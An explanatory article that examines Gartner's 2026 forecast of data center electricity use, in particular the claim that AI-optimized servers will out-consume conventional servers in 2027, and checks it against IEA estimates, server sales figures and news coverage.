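# Gartner's 2026 forecast that AI servers will use more electricity than conventional servers by 2027

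## How data center electricity is counted

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the equipment that keeps them running. Websites, cloud storage, company databases and most artificial intelligence (AI) services depend on data centers. AI has prompted forecasts of how much electricity they will use. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that data centers worldwide would use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, and that AI servers would use more electricity than conventional servers in 2027. Because no one measures the world total directly, checking such a forecast requires knowing a few terms and where the numbers come from.

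Gartner is a company that sells research and advice to business executives and technology suppliers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organization that advises its 32 member countries on energy. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy and serves Congress, federal agencies and the public.

### What a data center contains

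Most of a data center's electricity goes to servers, the computers that process data. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts their share at around 60% on average in modern data centers. Storage systems, which hold data centrally and keep backups, use around 5%. Networking equipment (the switches and routers that connect servers to one another and to outside networks) uses up to 5%.

Nearly all the electricity this equipment uses becomes heat, so a data center also needs cooling. Cooling accounts for about 7% of a site's total electricity use at an efficient hyperscale site and over 30% at a less efficient enterprise site. Hyperscale sites are the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta run. Enterprise sites belong to businesses or institutions that run them for their own use. Owners of colocation sites rent out space for other companies' machines.

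Batteries and generators provide backup power when the grid fails. Operators rarely need them, so they matter much more for reliability than for the yearly total. Power conversion adds to the total because every change of voltage turns a little electricity into heat. Cooling, conversion losses and lighting together make up the overhead.

Gartner divides its total into broader categories than the IEA does: conventional servers, AI-optimized servers, and "cooling and other infrastructure". It does not list storage and networking separately, so they must be counted in one of the three. Comparisons between Gartner's categories and the IEA's have to account for this.

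### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Energy is that rate multiplied by time, so a heater that draws one kilowatt (kW) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. For the world's data centers, the convenient units are the gigawatt (GW), which is a million kilowatts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh. Gartner's 565 TWh is therefore an average draw of about 64.5 GW (565 ÷ 8.76).

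Gartner's announcement also gives a worldwide "power demand" of 132 GW in 2026. Multiplying that by the hours in a year gives about twice the 565 TWh Gartner forecasts, probably because 132 GW is a measure of capacity rather than average draw. Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's report of April 2026, estimates that data centers had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and used 485 TWh, which puts their average draw at 48% of capacity. The same calculation with Gartner's 2026 figures gives 49%. Gartner does not define "power demand", so this is an inference.

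Spencer and Singh distinguish a data center's maximum designed capacity, which is what it could support when full, from its installed capacity, which covers only the equipment in place. Designed capacity is often larger because operators fill buildings in stages and keep some capacity spare. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* gives typical sizes of 10 to 25 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) for a traditional data center and more than 100 MW for a hyperscale AI one.

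Fuel use and emissions depend on total energy use, but power lines and substations have to carry the highest power that customers draw at one time. Disputes over whether a grid can cope are therefore mostly about gigawatts. A yearly total in terawatt-hours doesn't show this peak or how quickly demand changes. AI widens the gap between average and peak power. The chips in a large AI cluster compute together and then pause together to exchange data, and Spencer and Singh report swings of tens of megawatts, around half of rated capacity, in less than a second.

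### Conventional and AI-optimized servers

A conventional server does its work on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose chips. An AI-optimized server also has accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training and running AI models consist largely of such calculations.

The Dell PowerEdge R770 is a current conventional server with Intel Xeon processors. SPEC's *Dell Inc. PowerEdge R770 (Intel Xeon 6737P, 2.9 GHz)* (2026), a standardized benchmark result, lists its average draw at full load as 961 watts. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current AI-optimized server, has eight GPUs and two Xeon CPUs. NVIDIA states that it consumes 14.5 kW, with a system maximum of 15 kW. One DGX B300 can therefore draw as much power as fifteen of the Dell servers, so AI servers can use more electricity in total than conventional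 ones even if there are far fewer of them.

NVIDIA's 14.5 kW is a rated power, the maximum draw that the manufacturer states. The 961 watts is a measurement, used here because a server like the R770 has no single rated power, since buyers choose the processors, memory and drives. Component labels can be even more misleading. The DGX B300 has twelve power supplies of 3.2 kW each, 38.4 kW in all, but half of them are spares.

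Servers also draw power when idle. Dell (2024) reported 831 watts at full load and 197 watts when idle for another configuration of the R770. To estimate average draw, Spencer and Singh start with idle power and add a share of the gap between idle and maximum power, in proportion to how busy the server is. At half load, this method gives 514 watts for that machine, or 62% of its maximum. Their maximum is the most a server actually draws in operation, which they distinguish from rated power, "especially for accelerated servers".

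The rated power of AI hardware has risen quickly with each generation. Spencer and Singh give about 400 watts per chip and 13 kW per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, for NVIDIA's 2020 design. They give 1,000 watts per chip and 130 kW per rack for the Blackwell design, and the announced Rubin design is to reach 600 kW per rack. NVIDIA lists about 24 kW for an eight-GPU Rubin server, subject to change. A count of AI servers is therefore a poor guide to their electricity use unless it also records their generation.

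The forecasters' categories do not match exactly. Gartner's announcement does not define its term "AI-optimized server". The IEA's "accelerated server" is any server with accelerator chips, including those that run scientific simulations. Both categories cover only servers. The IEA's "AI-focused data center" is a whole facility, including its cooling and all other equipment, so a figure for such facilities will be higher than one for the AI servers they contain.

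### A worked example

Two ratios relate the power servers use to a data center's total electricity use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, including storage and networking. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Load factor is average power divided by either peak power or contracted capacity.

A hypothetical data center has a 10 MW grid contract. Its 400 AI-optimized servers are rated at 14.5 kW each, or 5.8 MW in total, but draw 70% of that on average. Its 1,000 conventional servers draw an average of 500 watts each.

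| | Average power (MW) | Electricity in a year (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers | 4.06 | 36 |
| Conventional servers | 0.50 | 4 |
| Storage and networking | 0.44 | 4 |
| Overhead | 1.50 | 13 |
| Whole facility | 6.50 | 57 |

The computing equipment averages 5 MW and the whole facility averages 6.5 MW, so the PUE is 1.3. The facility's load factor is 65% when its average draw is divided by the contracted 10 MW. If its highest draw during the year was 8 MW, its load factor measured against that peak is 81%. Both figures are correct, so interpreting a load factor requires knowing whether the average was divided by contracted capacity or peak draw.

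In this example, an analyst who knew only the grid contract and assumed that the facility used all the contracted power all year would estimate 88 GWh, more than 50% above the true figure. Assuming that the AI servers always ran at rated power would overstate their use by 43%. Gartner's crossover, the first year in which AI servers use more electricity than conventional servers, depends heavily on the share of rated power that AI servers draw in practice.

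Spencer and Singh estimate that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, of which 352 TWh went to computing equipment, giving an average PUE of 1.38. Their PUE estimates range from 1.13 for hyperscale sites to 1.89 for enterprise sites. As computing moves from company server rooms to hyperscale sites, overhead per unit of computing falls even if no individual building improves. PUE does not measure how much useful work servers do, because it counts an idle server's electricity the same way as a busy one's.

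### Why figures for past years are estimates

Utilities meter data centers to bill them, but nobody combines those readings into a world total. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review for a group of governments that cooperate on efficient equipment, explain that most governments do not yet collect or publish official statistics on data centers. Governments usually count this electricity under commercial buildings, together with offices and shops. A server room in a hospital may not have its own meter. The IEA described the historical data as "quite patchy and uncertain" in its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), and in its 2026 summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure.

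Kamiya and Coroamă examined more than 100 publications, and the global estimates of data center electricity use in the studies they judged to be of high quality still ranged from 210 to 440 TWh for 2023. They compared those studies with regional totals and with energy data from 60 of the largest operators, and estimated 300 to 380 TWh for that year, excluding cryptocurrency mining. For 2025, Gartner's figure is 447 TWh and the IEA's is 485 TWh, a difference of about 8%, even though both organizations published after the year had ended. Two forecasts for 2030 can therefore disagree partly because they start from different estimates of past use.

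Kamiya and Coroamă sort the methods by what they start from. Bottom-up studies multiply the number of machines by the power each draws and add overhead. They show what drives the total, but they need a lot of data, some of it expensive or proprietary. Other studies add up consumption that companies or countries have measured or estimated. These totals are generally reliable for the places they cover, but they rarely separate types of server and must be scaled up to give a global figure. The weakest method extrapolates from an earlier estimate using a proxy such as internet traffic. The studies that Kamiya and Coroamă rated lowest all used this method, and their figures for 2023 ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh.

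Each kind of evidence on Gartner's forecast covers a different part of the question. Server sales show how fast buyers are moving to AI hardware, but they are measured in dollars and units, which do not convert neatly into electricity. Chip counts, combined with measurements of the power the chips draw in use, give an independent estimate for AI servers alone. The IEA's model estimates electricity use from the bottom up for all the equipment in the world's data centers. The EIA and several research institutes project data center electricity use in the United States, which has about half of the world's installed capacity. Metered and reported consumption comes closest to direct observation but is available only for certain countries and companies. Earlier forecasts whose target years have passed indicate how large the errors can be. Data from grid operators help in judging whether there will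 be enough supply, and what companies pay and build to get electricity indicates how far access to power limits their expansion.

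## What Gartner forecast in 2026

Gartner released its forecast on June 10, 2026, with one table for the years 2025 to 2027 and a few figures for 2030. It predicted that AI-optimized servers will use more electricity than conventional servers in 2027, that data centers as a whole will use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, about 2.7 times as much as in 2025, and that the grid will not be able to supply all the data centers that companies want to build. Much of the later coverage conflated these predictions, but any of them could turn out right while the others turn out wrong. For example, AI servers could overtake conventional ones in a year when total data center use hardly grew, and total use could double without a shortage.

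The table below gives Gartner's figures in terawatt-hours, with growth over the previous year in brackets.

| | Conventional servers | AI-optimized servers | Cooling and other infrastructure | All data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 193 (+0.9%) | 95 (+83.6%) | 159 (+10.5%) | 447 (+15.5%) |
| 2026 | 195 (+1.2%) | 175 (+84.2%) | 195 (+22.6%) | 565 (+26.4%) |
| 2027 | 200 (+2.4%) | 258 (+47.8%) | 243 (+24.6%) | 702 (+24.1%) |

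The 2027 entries add up to 701 because Gartner rounded them. For 2030, Gartner published only a total of over 1,200 TWh, not split by type of equipment, and a worldwide "power demand" of 290 GW, compared with 104 GW in 2025 and 132 GW in 2026. Its announcement has no figures for 2028, 2029 or individual countries.

Morgan (2026), in *More Power To You*, an article for the technology site The Next Platform, used the table's 2025 growth rates to calculate a total of 387 TWh for 2024. Growth from that total to 1,200 TWh in 2030 averages 20.8% a year, while Morgan expects the world's electricity consumption to grow by about 3% a year. The same method gives 191 TWh for conventional servers in 2024 and 52 TWh for AI-optimized ones. On Gartner's figures, conventional servers used nearly four times as much electricity as AI servers in 2024 and twice as much in 2025.

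### How much electricity AI servers add each year

AI servers' electricity use grows by 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027. The growth rate falls from 84% to 48% only because the second increase starts from a larger base. An extra 80 TWh a year is an average draw of about 9 GW, not counting cooling.

AI servers' electricity use rose by about 43 TWh in 2025. Gartner expects the yearly increase to almost double in 2026 and then level off. It gives no reason for the leveling off. A shortage of chips or grid connections could cause it, as could the retirement of older AI servers, because the increase is net of servers that operators switch off.

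AI servers account for 80 of the 118 TWh that Gartner expects data centers to add in 2026. Cooling and other infrastructure account for 36 TWh, and conventional servers for 2 TWh.

The forecast requires yearly additions to keep rising after 2027. Going from 702 TWh in 2027 to 1,200 TWh in 2030 takes an average of 166 TWh a year, compared with 118 in 2026 and 137 in 2027. If data centers kept adding 137 TWh a year, their electricity use would pass twice the 447 TWh of 2025 in 2029 and reach about 1,113 TWh in 2030. The claim that use will more than double by 2030 therefore has much more room for error than the specific figure of 1,200 TWh, provided that the figures for 2026 and 2027 are about right.

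### What Gartner does not publish

Gartner's press releases on IT spending include a short note on method, but its electricity release does not. In the February spending release, Gartner (2026) explains that its forecast relies heavily on an analysis of sales by more than a thousand vendors. Gartner may well start its electricity forecast from the same sales records, estimate how many servers are running and multiply by the power each one draws, but it has not confirmed this publicly. It also has not published the share of rated power it assumes AI servers draw.

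Gartner also gives no error range. It reports electricity use to the nearest terawatt-hour and growth to a tenth of a percent, even for 2025, for which the IEA's estimate of the total is 8% higher. This precision comes from the arithmetic and is little indication of how well anyone knows these quantities.

Gartner's release also does not define "data center", so it is unclear whether the figures include server rooms in offices or cryptocurrency mining. Morgan estimates that there are 11,500 to 12,000 very large data centers and another seven million or so smaller ones, and guesses that the large commercial sites use about 75% of the electricity. A forecast that left out the small sites would omit many conventional servers but few AI servers, so it would show the crossover happening earlier than a forecast that included them.

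Gartner's table has no separate figures for storage and networking equipment, but Gartner most likely counts both under "cooling and other infrastructure". The two server categories add up to 288 TWh in 2025, and the total of 447 TWh is 1.55 times as large. If the server categories included storage and networking, 1.55 would be the world's average PUE, well above the 1.38 that Spencer and Singh estimate. With a PUE of 1.38, all computing equipment would use roughly 324 TWh (447 ÷ 1.38), leaving 36 TWh for storage and networking after subtracting the servers. That is 8% of the total, in line with the IEA's combined share of up to about 10%.

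That category grows by 24.6% in 2027, while the two kinds of server together grow by about 24%. Gartner evidently doesn't expect overhead per unit of computing to fall that year, although computing is moving to large sites that need less cooling than older server rooms. If it did fall, the total for 2027 would be below 702 TWh, but the comparison between the two kinds of server would not change.

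A report that Gartner sells probably contains some of the missing definitions. In the Australian version of the announcement, dated June 11, Gartner (2026) refers clients to *Forecast: Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption, Worldwide, 2024-2030, 1Q26*. The label "1Q26" suggests that the forecast dates from the first quarter of 2026, which would make it a few months old when the public first saw it.

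### What AI servers overtake

Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will overtake conventional servers in electricity use in 2027. The same table allows two other comparisons, and one of them gives the opposite result.

| Comparison for 2027 | AI side (TWh) | Other side (TWh) | AI ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers against conventional servers | 258 | 200 | Yes |
| The same, with cooling and other infrastructure shared in proportion to server use | 395 | 306 | Yes |
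| AI-optimized servers against everything else in data centers | 258 | 443 | No |

Dividing the infrastructure electricity in proportion to server use multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. An unequal division could, because AI servers sit mostly in large new facilities, which have much less overhead than enterprise sites. The two totals would be equal if AI servers accounted for about 92 of the 243 TWh of infrastructure electricity and conventional servers for the other 151. Cooling and other equipment would then use 0.36 kWh for every kilowatt-hour an AI server uses, and 0.75 kWh for every kilowatt-hour a conventional server uses.

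A gap that wide is possible, but many conventional servers also run in efficient hyperscale sites, and large AI clusters need a lot of networking equipment, both of which narrow the gap. AI probably still uses more electricity than conventional computing in 2027 when infrastructure is included, but this is less certain than when only the servers are compared.

Gartner forecasts that AI servers will use 258 TWh in 2027, or 37% of all data center electricity, up from 21% in 2025 and 31% in 2026.

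News headlines in July widened Gartner's claim. According to the headline of a Tom's Hardware article published on July 9, AI servers will use more power by 2027 than "all conventional data center hardware combined". If "hardware" means servers, this matches Gartner's forecast, and the article itself compares AI hardware with conventional servers. But readers could easily take the word to include storage and network switches. Based on the IEA's shares, those would use up to 70 TWh in 2027, bringing the conventional total to as much as 270 TWh, slightly more than the 258 TWh for AI servers. Some of that storage and networking serves AI, so it is unclear which side would use more under this reading. If "hardware" also includes cooling equipment, the headline is wrong by a wide margin.

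TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* appeared a day later and credits Tom's Hardware as its source. According to its headline, AI servers use more electricity than "every conventional data center", which compares servers alone with whole buildings. If infrastructure electricity is divided in proportion, conventional data centers would use 306 TWh in 2027, and AI servers would not overtake them. The body of the article instead describes AI-optimized data centers overtaking conventional ones. That fairly describes the second comparison in the table, but the article gives their use as 258 TWh, which covers only the servers.

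Tom's Hardware also attributes the 195 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure in 2026 to cooling alone, and describes it as a growing share of the total. If it were all cooling, cooling would average 35% of data center electricity worldwide, above the roughly 30% that the IEA gives for inefficient enterprise sites. The share also falls rather than grows, from 36% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, and stays at 35% in 2027.

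### How wrong the forecast could be before the crossover moves

AI servers' electricity use can grow much more slowly than Gartner expects and still overtake that of conventional servers in 2027. It needs to rise by a little over 14% from 175 TWh in 2026 to pass conventional servers' 200 TWh, and Gartner forecasts a 48% rise.

That test is generous because it takes the 2026 figure as given, and most of 2026 still lay ahead when Gartner made the forecast. Starting from 95 TWh in 2025, AI servers need to grow by about 45% a year to overtake conventional servers in 2027. Gartner forecasts growth of 84% in 2026 and 48% in 2027. AI servers need to add 105 TWh over the two years, a bit under two-thirds of the 163 TWh Gartner forecasts. If they repeated their 2025 increase of 43 TWh each year, they would reach 181 TWh in 2027 and about 224 TWh in 2028, overtaking conventional servers one year later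 than forecast.

An error in the starting level could affect the forecast as much as slower growth. Gartner's 95 TWh for 2025 is an estimate, and its assumptions probably affect the later years too. If the AI figures were 29% too high throughout, AI servers would use 200 TWh in 2027, the same as conventional servers. A single wrong assumption could cause an error that large. In a hypothetical case, Gartner might have assumed that AI servers draw 70% of their rated power on average when the true share was 54%.

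Smaller errors in opposite directions could also close the gap. If the AI figure were 13% too high and the conventional figure 13% too low, the two would be about equal in 2027. Classification matters too, because moving one terawatt-hour from one category to the other changes the gap by two. Reclassifying 29 TWh of AI-optimized server use as conventional, 11% of the AI figure, would make the totals equal. Forecasters might differ, for example, on how to classify servers used for scientific simulation.

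Gartner has made larger revisions than this. In November 2024, it estimated that running additional AI-optimized servers would take 500 TWh a year by 2027 (Gartner, 2024), nearly twice its current figure, though it may have counted differently then.

Errors in the other direction would bring the crossover forward. AI servers would overtake conventional ones in 2026 if they used 11% more electricity that year than Gartner expects. Even on Gartner's figures, AI servers may already be drawing more power than conventional ones at any given moment. A yearly total roughly matches the rate of use in the middle of that year, so between mid-2026 and mid-2027 the AI rate rises from 175 to 258 TWh a year, and the conventional rate from 195 to 200. If both rise steadily, they become equal around the beginning of October 2026, though conventional servers would still use more electricity over 2026 as a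 whole.

### What the gigawatt figures measure

Gartner expects data center electricity consumption to grow by 26% in 2026 and "power demand" by 27%. The headline of its main release uses the 26% figure and the headline of its Australian release uses the 27% figure, but these are growth rates for different quantities. In 2025 data centers used 447 TWh of electricity, an average draw of 51 GW, which is 49% of the 104 GW that Gartner gives for power demand. The ratio is the same for 2026.

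For 2030, 1,200 TWh is an average of 137 GW, or 47% of 290 GW. At a ratio of 49%, 290 GW would be about 1,245 TWh, which fits Gartner's "over 1,200TWh". The steady ratio suggests that Gartner derives one series from the other, or both from the same model of capacity.

The gigawatt figure more likely measures installed capacity than peak demand, the highest power that data centers draw at one time. The figure is twice their average draw, a ratio close to the IEA's for installed capacity, and the client report's title includes the words "Power Capacity and Consumption". Worldwide peak demand is unlikely to be twice the average, since most data centers run day and night and their busiest hours fall at different times in different countries.

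It is still unclear which kind of capacity Gartner means. Morgan describes the gigawatts as power allocated to data centers, which suggests the amount operators have reserved from utilities, whether or not they have installed equipment to use it. Tom's Hardware describes them as peak capacity that is still to be built, permitted and connected. That might be true of part of the growth to 2030, but it cannot be true of the 104 GW for 2025, because data centers were already drawing about half of that amount.

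Definitions of data center capacity vary. S&P Global, a data company, counts 62 GW in the United States and 34 GW in China as of March 2026, or 96 GW in all. Gartner's worldwide figure for 2025 is 104 GW, which would leave only 8 GW for the rest of the world. The later date of S&P Global's count explains part of this, since Gartner expects 132 GW for 2026, but S&P Global probably also defines capacity more broadly than Gartner does.

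S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to American data centers in 2025, including those that mine cryptocurrency. Drawing that much all year would have used 564 TWh, about what Gartner forecasts for all the world's data centers in 2026. So this must be a capacity or peak figure too, despite the word "supplied".

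### The July coverage

Reports of the forecast appeared within days of its release. Morgan's article came out on June 15, and *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026), published the same day, focused on access to power as a limit on AI. A second round of articles in July included several figures that are not in the June announcement, and some readers may have thought these articles described a new forecast.

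The earliest of these seems to be Le Monde Informatique's *La consommation électrique des datacenters s'envole en 2026*, published on July 8. It is a French adaptation of an article that Andy Patrizio wrote for the news service of IDG, a technology publisher. Patrizio's version adds that the United States will use about 204 TWh in 2026, 36% of the world total, and that AI data centers will account for 68 TWh of this. It also cites Linglan Wang, the Gartner analyst quoted in the June release, who expects AI servers to use nearly half of all data center electricity by 2030. Wang says the forecast already allows for component shortages, delayed or canceled data center projects and the effects of the conflict with Iran.

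The article links to the June 10 release, and its worldwide terawatt-hour figures all match Gartner's. Its gigawatt figures (105, 133 and 291) are each one higher than Gartner's, apparently because of rounding. The July article was therefore new coverage of the June forecast, with some extra detail that probably came from Wang or the client report. Tom's Hardware repeated that detail the next day, and TechRadar took it from Tom's Hardware, so the three articles are not independent confirmation of one another. Gartner did publish a new forecast that month, but Gartner (2026) covered IT spending, not electricity.

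Le Monde Informatique and Tom's Hardware both attribute the 68 TWh to data centers dedicated to AI, which would include cooling, but the figure is more likely to cover AI-optimized servers alone. In that case, these servers would account for 33% of American data center consumption, close to the 31% that Gartner gives for the world, and the United States would have 39% of the world's AI server consumption. If the 68 TWh covered whole facilities, the servers in them would use about 44 TWh. The country would then have only a quarter of the world's AI server consumption but 36% of all data center consumption, which is hard to believe given how many of the largest AI companies are American.

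TechRadar also mixed up two percentages. In one of its summary points, it says AI data centers account for 36% of US data center power consumption. Their share is one-third. The 36% is the US share of the world total, as the article correctly states further down.

Wang's estimate for 2030 is consistent with the June table. Nearly half of 1,200 TWh is a little under 600 TWh, so AI servers would still use less than everything else in data centers combined. If cooling and other infrastructure kept its 35% share, it would use about 420 TWh, leaving roughly 200 TWh for conventional servers, the same as in 2027. To reach almost 600 TWh by 2030 from 258 TWh in 2027, AI servers would have to add more than 100 TWh a year, compared with the roughly 80 TWh a year that Gartner expects in 2026 and 2027.

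Gartner's totals already include an allowance for delayed projects, so subtracting more for them could count the same delays twice. Gartner has not made public the size of that allowance or its assumption about how long the conflict with Iran will affect energy and supply chains. The forecast could still be too high if delays are worse than Gartner expected, or too low if they ease.

The July articles also changed Gartner's claim about a power shortage. Gartner said in its June release that consumption will exceed 1,200 TWh by 2030 and that grid supply will be insufficient for future data center construction. Tom's Hardware and TechRadar reported that supply will fall short once consumption passes 1,200 TWh. Gartner gave no such threshold, and one would be hard to reconcile with its statement that power already constrains AI capacity.

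As of early December 2026, the June figures appear to be Gartner's latest public forecast of data center electricity use, but Gartner may soon revise them. Its previous forecast, 980 TWh in 2030 (Gartner, 2025), came out on November 17, 2025, during its IT infrastructure conference in London. Gartner's analysts are due to discuss data center power again at the Las Vegas conference on December 8–10. The label on the client report suggests quarterly editions, so paying clients may already have newer numbers.

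## Server sales and the shift to AI hardware

Gartner's electricity forecast most likely starts from records of server sales. Several other firms publish similar figures, which allow a partial check on the steep rise in electricity use that Gartner forecasts for AI-optimized servers. They allow a better check on its forecast for conventional servers, whose electricity use it expects to grow by only 1 to 2% a year.

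### What buyers bought in 2025 and 2026

International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, estimates that server makers' revenue rose 80% in 2025, to $444.1 billion (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*). IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026), updated in October, forecasts that revenue will rise another 54% in 2026, to $685.1 billion, while the number of servers shipped will rise by only about 12%.

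*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) breaks down sales in the second quarter of 2026 by type of server. In the table below, revenue for servers without accelerators is the total minus revenue for the other two types. The unit counts are revenue divided by IDC's average prices of $170,200 for a GPU server and $13,000 for a server without accelerators.

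| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Change on a year earlier | Units (million) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | 87.4 | +28% | 0.51 | −11% |
| Other accelerated servers | 27.5 | +238% | not published | not published |
| Servers without accelerators | 51.4 | +56% | 3.95 | +17% |
| All servers | 166.3 | +52% | not published | +15% |

"Other accelerated" servers contain custom or reprogrammable chips instead of GPUs. The category includes servers built around the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The two accelerated types together accounted for 69% of revenue.

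TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, similarly forecast that AI servers would make up 17% of the servers shipped in 2026 but 74% of the market's value, according to TechChannel News' *Next wave of cloud and AI adoption to drive demand*.

All these trackers record what manufacturers sell, not how many machines are running. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 1.5% Year Over Year*, an older release, describes the firm's methods only as "proprietary tools and research processes". Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, also tracks sales of processors, memory and drives, and links them to shipments of complete servers. In IDC's second-quarter total, 54% of revenue went to contract manufacturers that sell directly to large customers such as cloud companies. Those deals are probably harder to observe than sales by brands such as Dell.

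The trackers disagree about how many servers are shipped. Gartner's *Market Share* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.94 million for the second quarter of 2025, while IDC's prices and revenues for the same quarter imply at least 3.9 million. Part of the gap may come from different rules for counting large systems. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 trays, which a tracker could count as one server or as 18. IDC has evidently considered the question, since the contents list of the server taxonomy it sells (IDC, 2026) has entries for "rackscale servers" and for how the firm recognizes units.

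Forecasts of AI server sales have also gone out of date quickly. In July 2025, Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (O'Connell, 2025) projected that spending on AI-optimized servers would grow by 26.9% a year and reach $461 billion in 2029. Steady growth at that rate would mean about $226 billion in 2026. IDC's figures for accelerated servers total $201 billion for the first half of 2026 alone, although IDC measures vendor revenue and O'Connell measured end-user spending.

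### Why neither revenue nor unit counts track electricity

In the second quarter of 2026, GPU servers made up about 12% of the combined shipments of GPU servers and conventional servers (those without accelerators), and 63% of the combined revenue. If an average GPU server draws 5 kW and an average conventional server 500 watts, the GPU servers sold that quarter would draw 2.6 GW, or 56% of the total, and the conventional ones 2.0 GW.

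Unit shares understate the shift to AI because they count a server drawing several kilowatts the same as one drawing half a kilowatt. Revenue shares can err in either direction. At IDC's average prices, a conventional server drawing 500 watts costs $26 per watt, and a GPU server costs the same per watt if it draws about 6.5 kW. Revenue shares therefore overstate GPU servers' share of the new machines' electricity use if those servers draw less than 6.5 kW on average, and understate it if they draw more. A server with one or two GPUs draws much less than that, while an eight-GPU DGX B300 running at 70% of rated power draws about 10 kW. IDC does not publish the mix of GPU servers sold, so the direction of the error is unclear.

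Server revenue overstates how far electricity use has shifted to AI hardware, because most of the conventional servers now running date from earlier years. Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use 47% of server electricity in 2026, while accelerated servers accounted for 69% of second-quarter server revenue.

Rising prices also distort growth rates, because a higher price for the same component doesn't increase its electricity use. GPU servers cost 44% more on average than a year earlier, and servers without accelerators cost 34% more. Stolarski and colleagues report that vendors mainly blame memory and flash storage costs and component rationing.

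The 11% fall in GPU server shipments is not good evidence that AI hardware is adding less to electricity use, because buyers have been moving to larger systems with more powerful chips, and revenue from other accelerated servers more than tripled. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) predicts that AI server shipments will grow by more than 28% in 2026 as a whole, and that nearly 28% of those servers will use custom chips.

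A 28% rise in AI server shipments would not by itself account for the growth in electricity use that Gartner forecasts. In Gartner's figures, the increase in AI servers' electricity use is about 86% larger in 2026 than in 2025. If shipments grow by 28%, each new server has to use about 45% more electricity than those added in 2025. That is a large increase for one year, but NVIDIA's recent designs have raised the power of each chip and rack by more than that from one generation to the next. The calculation is rough because many servers sold late in one year use most of their first year's electricity in the next.

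### How the stock of servers changes

To estimate electricity use from sales, an analyst starts with the number of servers in use at the beginning of a year, adds those that operators switch on during the year and subtracts those they retire. The analyst then uses the bottom-up method described earlier to convert the average number in use into electricity use.

The retirement rate depends on how long operators keep their machines. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) projected that hyperscalers would replace 20% of their general-purpose servers in 2024. At that rate, a server stays in use for about five years. Many companies outside the cloud business probably keep theirs longer.

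Most new conventional servers replace old ones. If the servers last five years and sales hold steady, the number in use stays the same even when millions are sold. Few AI servers are old enough to retire, so nearly every one sold adds to electricity use. On Gartner's figures, AI servers' electricity use more than triples between 2024 and 2026, so about 70% of the 2026 total goes to capacity added since 2024.

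The table below shows a hypothetical company with 1,000 conventional servers that draw 400 watts each. The company retires 200 of them in a year, and each new server can do the work of three old ones.

| | Servers bought | Power of each new server | Servers at year's end | Total power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same power per server | 200 | 400 W | 1,000 | 400 kW | +40% |
| Higher power per server | 200 | 500 W | 1,000 | 420 kW | +40% |
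| Higher power, fewer servers | 160 | 500 W | 960 | 400 kW | +28% |

In the first case, the number of servers and their electricity use stay flat while the company's computing capacity grows by 40%. About 67 of the new servers take over the work of the 200 retired machines, leaving 133 for new work. In the second case, each new server draws 25% more power than an old one, as may happen when manufacturers put more processor cores in each machine, and total power rises by 5%. The company can avoid this increase by buying fewer servers, as in the third case. Electricity use by conventional servers can therefore stay flat while demand for computing grows, provided that buyers use most of the efficiency gain to run fewer machines or to do more work with the same number.

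The same arithmetic suggests that Gartner's 2025 total for conventional servers, 193 TWh, is plausible. That total is an average draw of 22 GW. At the rate Kim and colleagues counted, five years of shipments would come to 59 million servers, each drawing about 370 watts. IDC's higher count, excluding accelerated servers, would mean about 67 million servers at 330 watts each. The Dell R770 described earlier would draw around 355 watts at a quarter of full load. This calculation cannot test Gartner's growth rate.

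### The case for flat conventional use

Cloud companies are replacing old servers with fewer, more capable ones. In Lightwave's *Hyperscaler AI deployments accelerate Q2 data center capex by 43%*, a report on Dell'Oro's figures for 2025, the analyst Baron Fung says that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were using new processors to improve "server consolidation and efficiency". The four companies also expanded their general-purpose computing capacity, according to the same article. Consolidation therefore slows the growth in electricity use but may not stop it.

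Other businesses have shifted their budgets toward AI. In *Market Share*, Gartner's Goyal, Low and colleagues (2026) found that enterprises were prioritizing AI-optimized servers at the end of 2025. Seminara and Fernandez described on-premises spending in the same period as cautious. In *Global server market, 2Q 2026*, an analysis for the Taiwanese publisher DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) reports that shipments by branded vendors fell by 5.6% from the previous quarter, partly because general enterprises resisted higher prices.

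Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*, conclude that shortages of memory, flash storage, processors and hard drives held back sales of conventional servers in the first quarter of 2026. They also say that revenue from servers without accelerators declined slightly, but their figures for the other categories imply that it rose from about $31 billion to $36 billion. The 2.9% decline in their release is for x86 servers, which use the type of processor that Intel and AMD make, and that category includes many AI servers.

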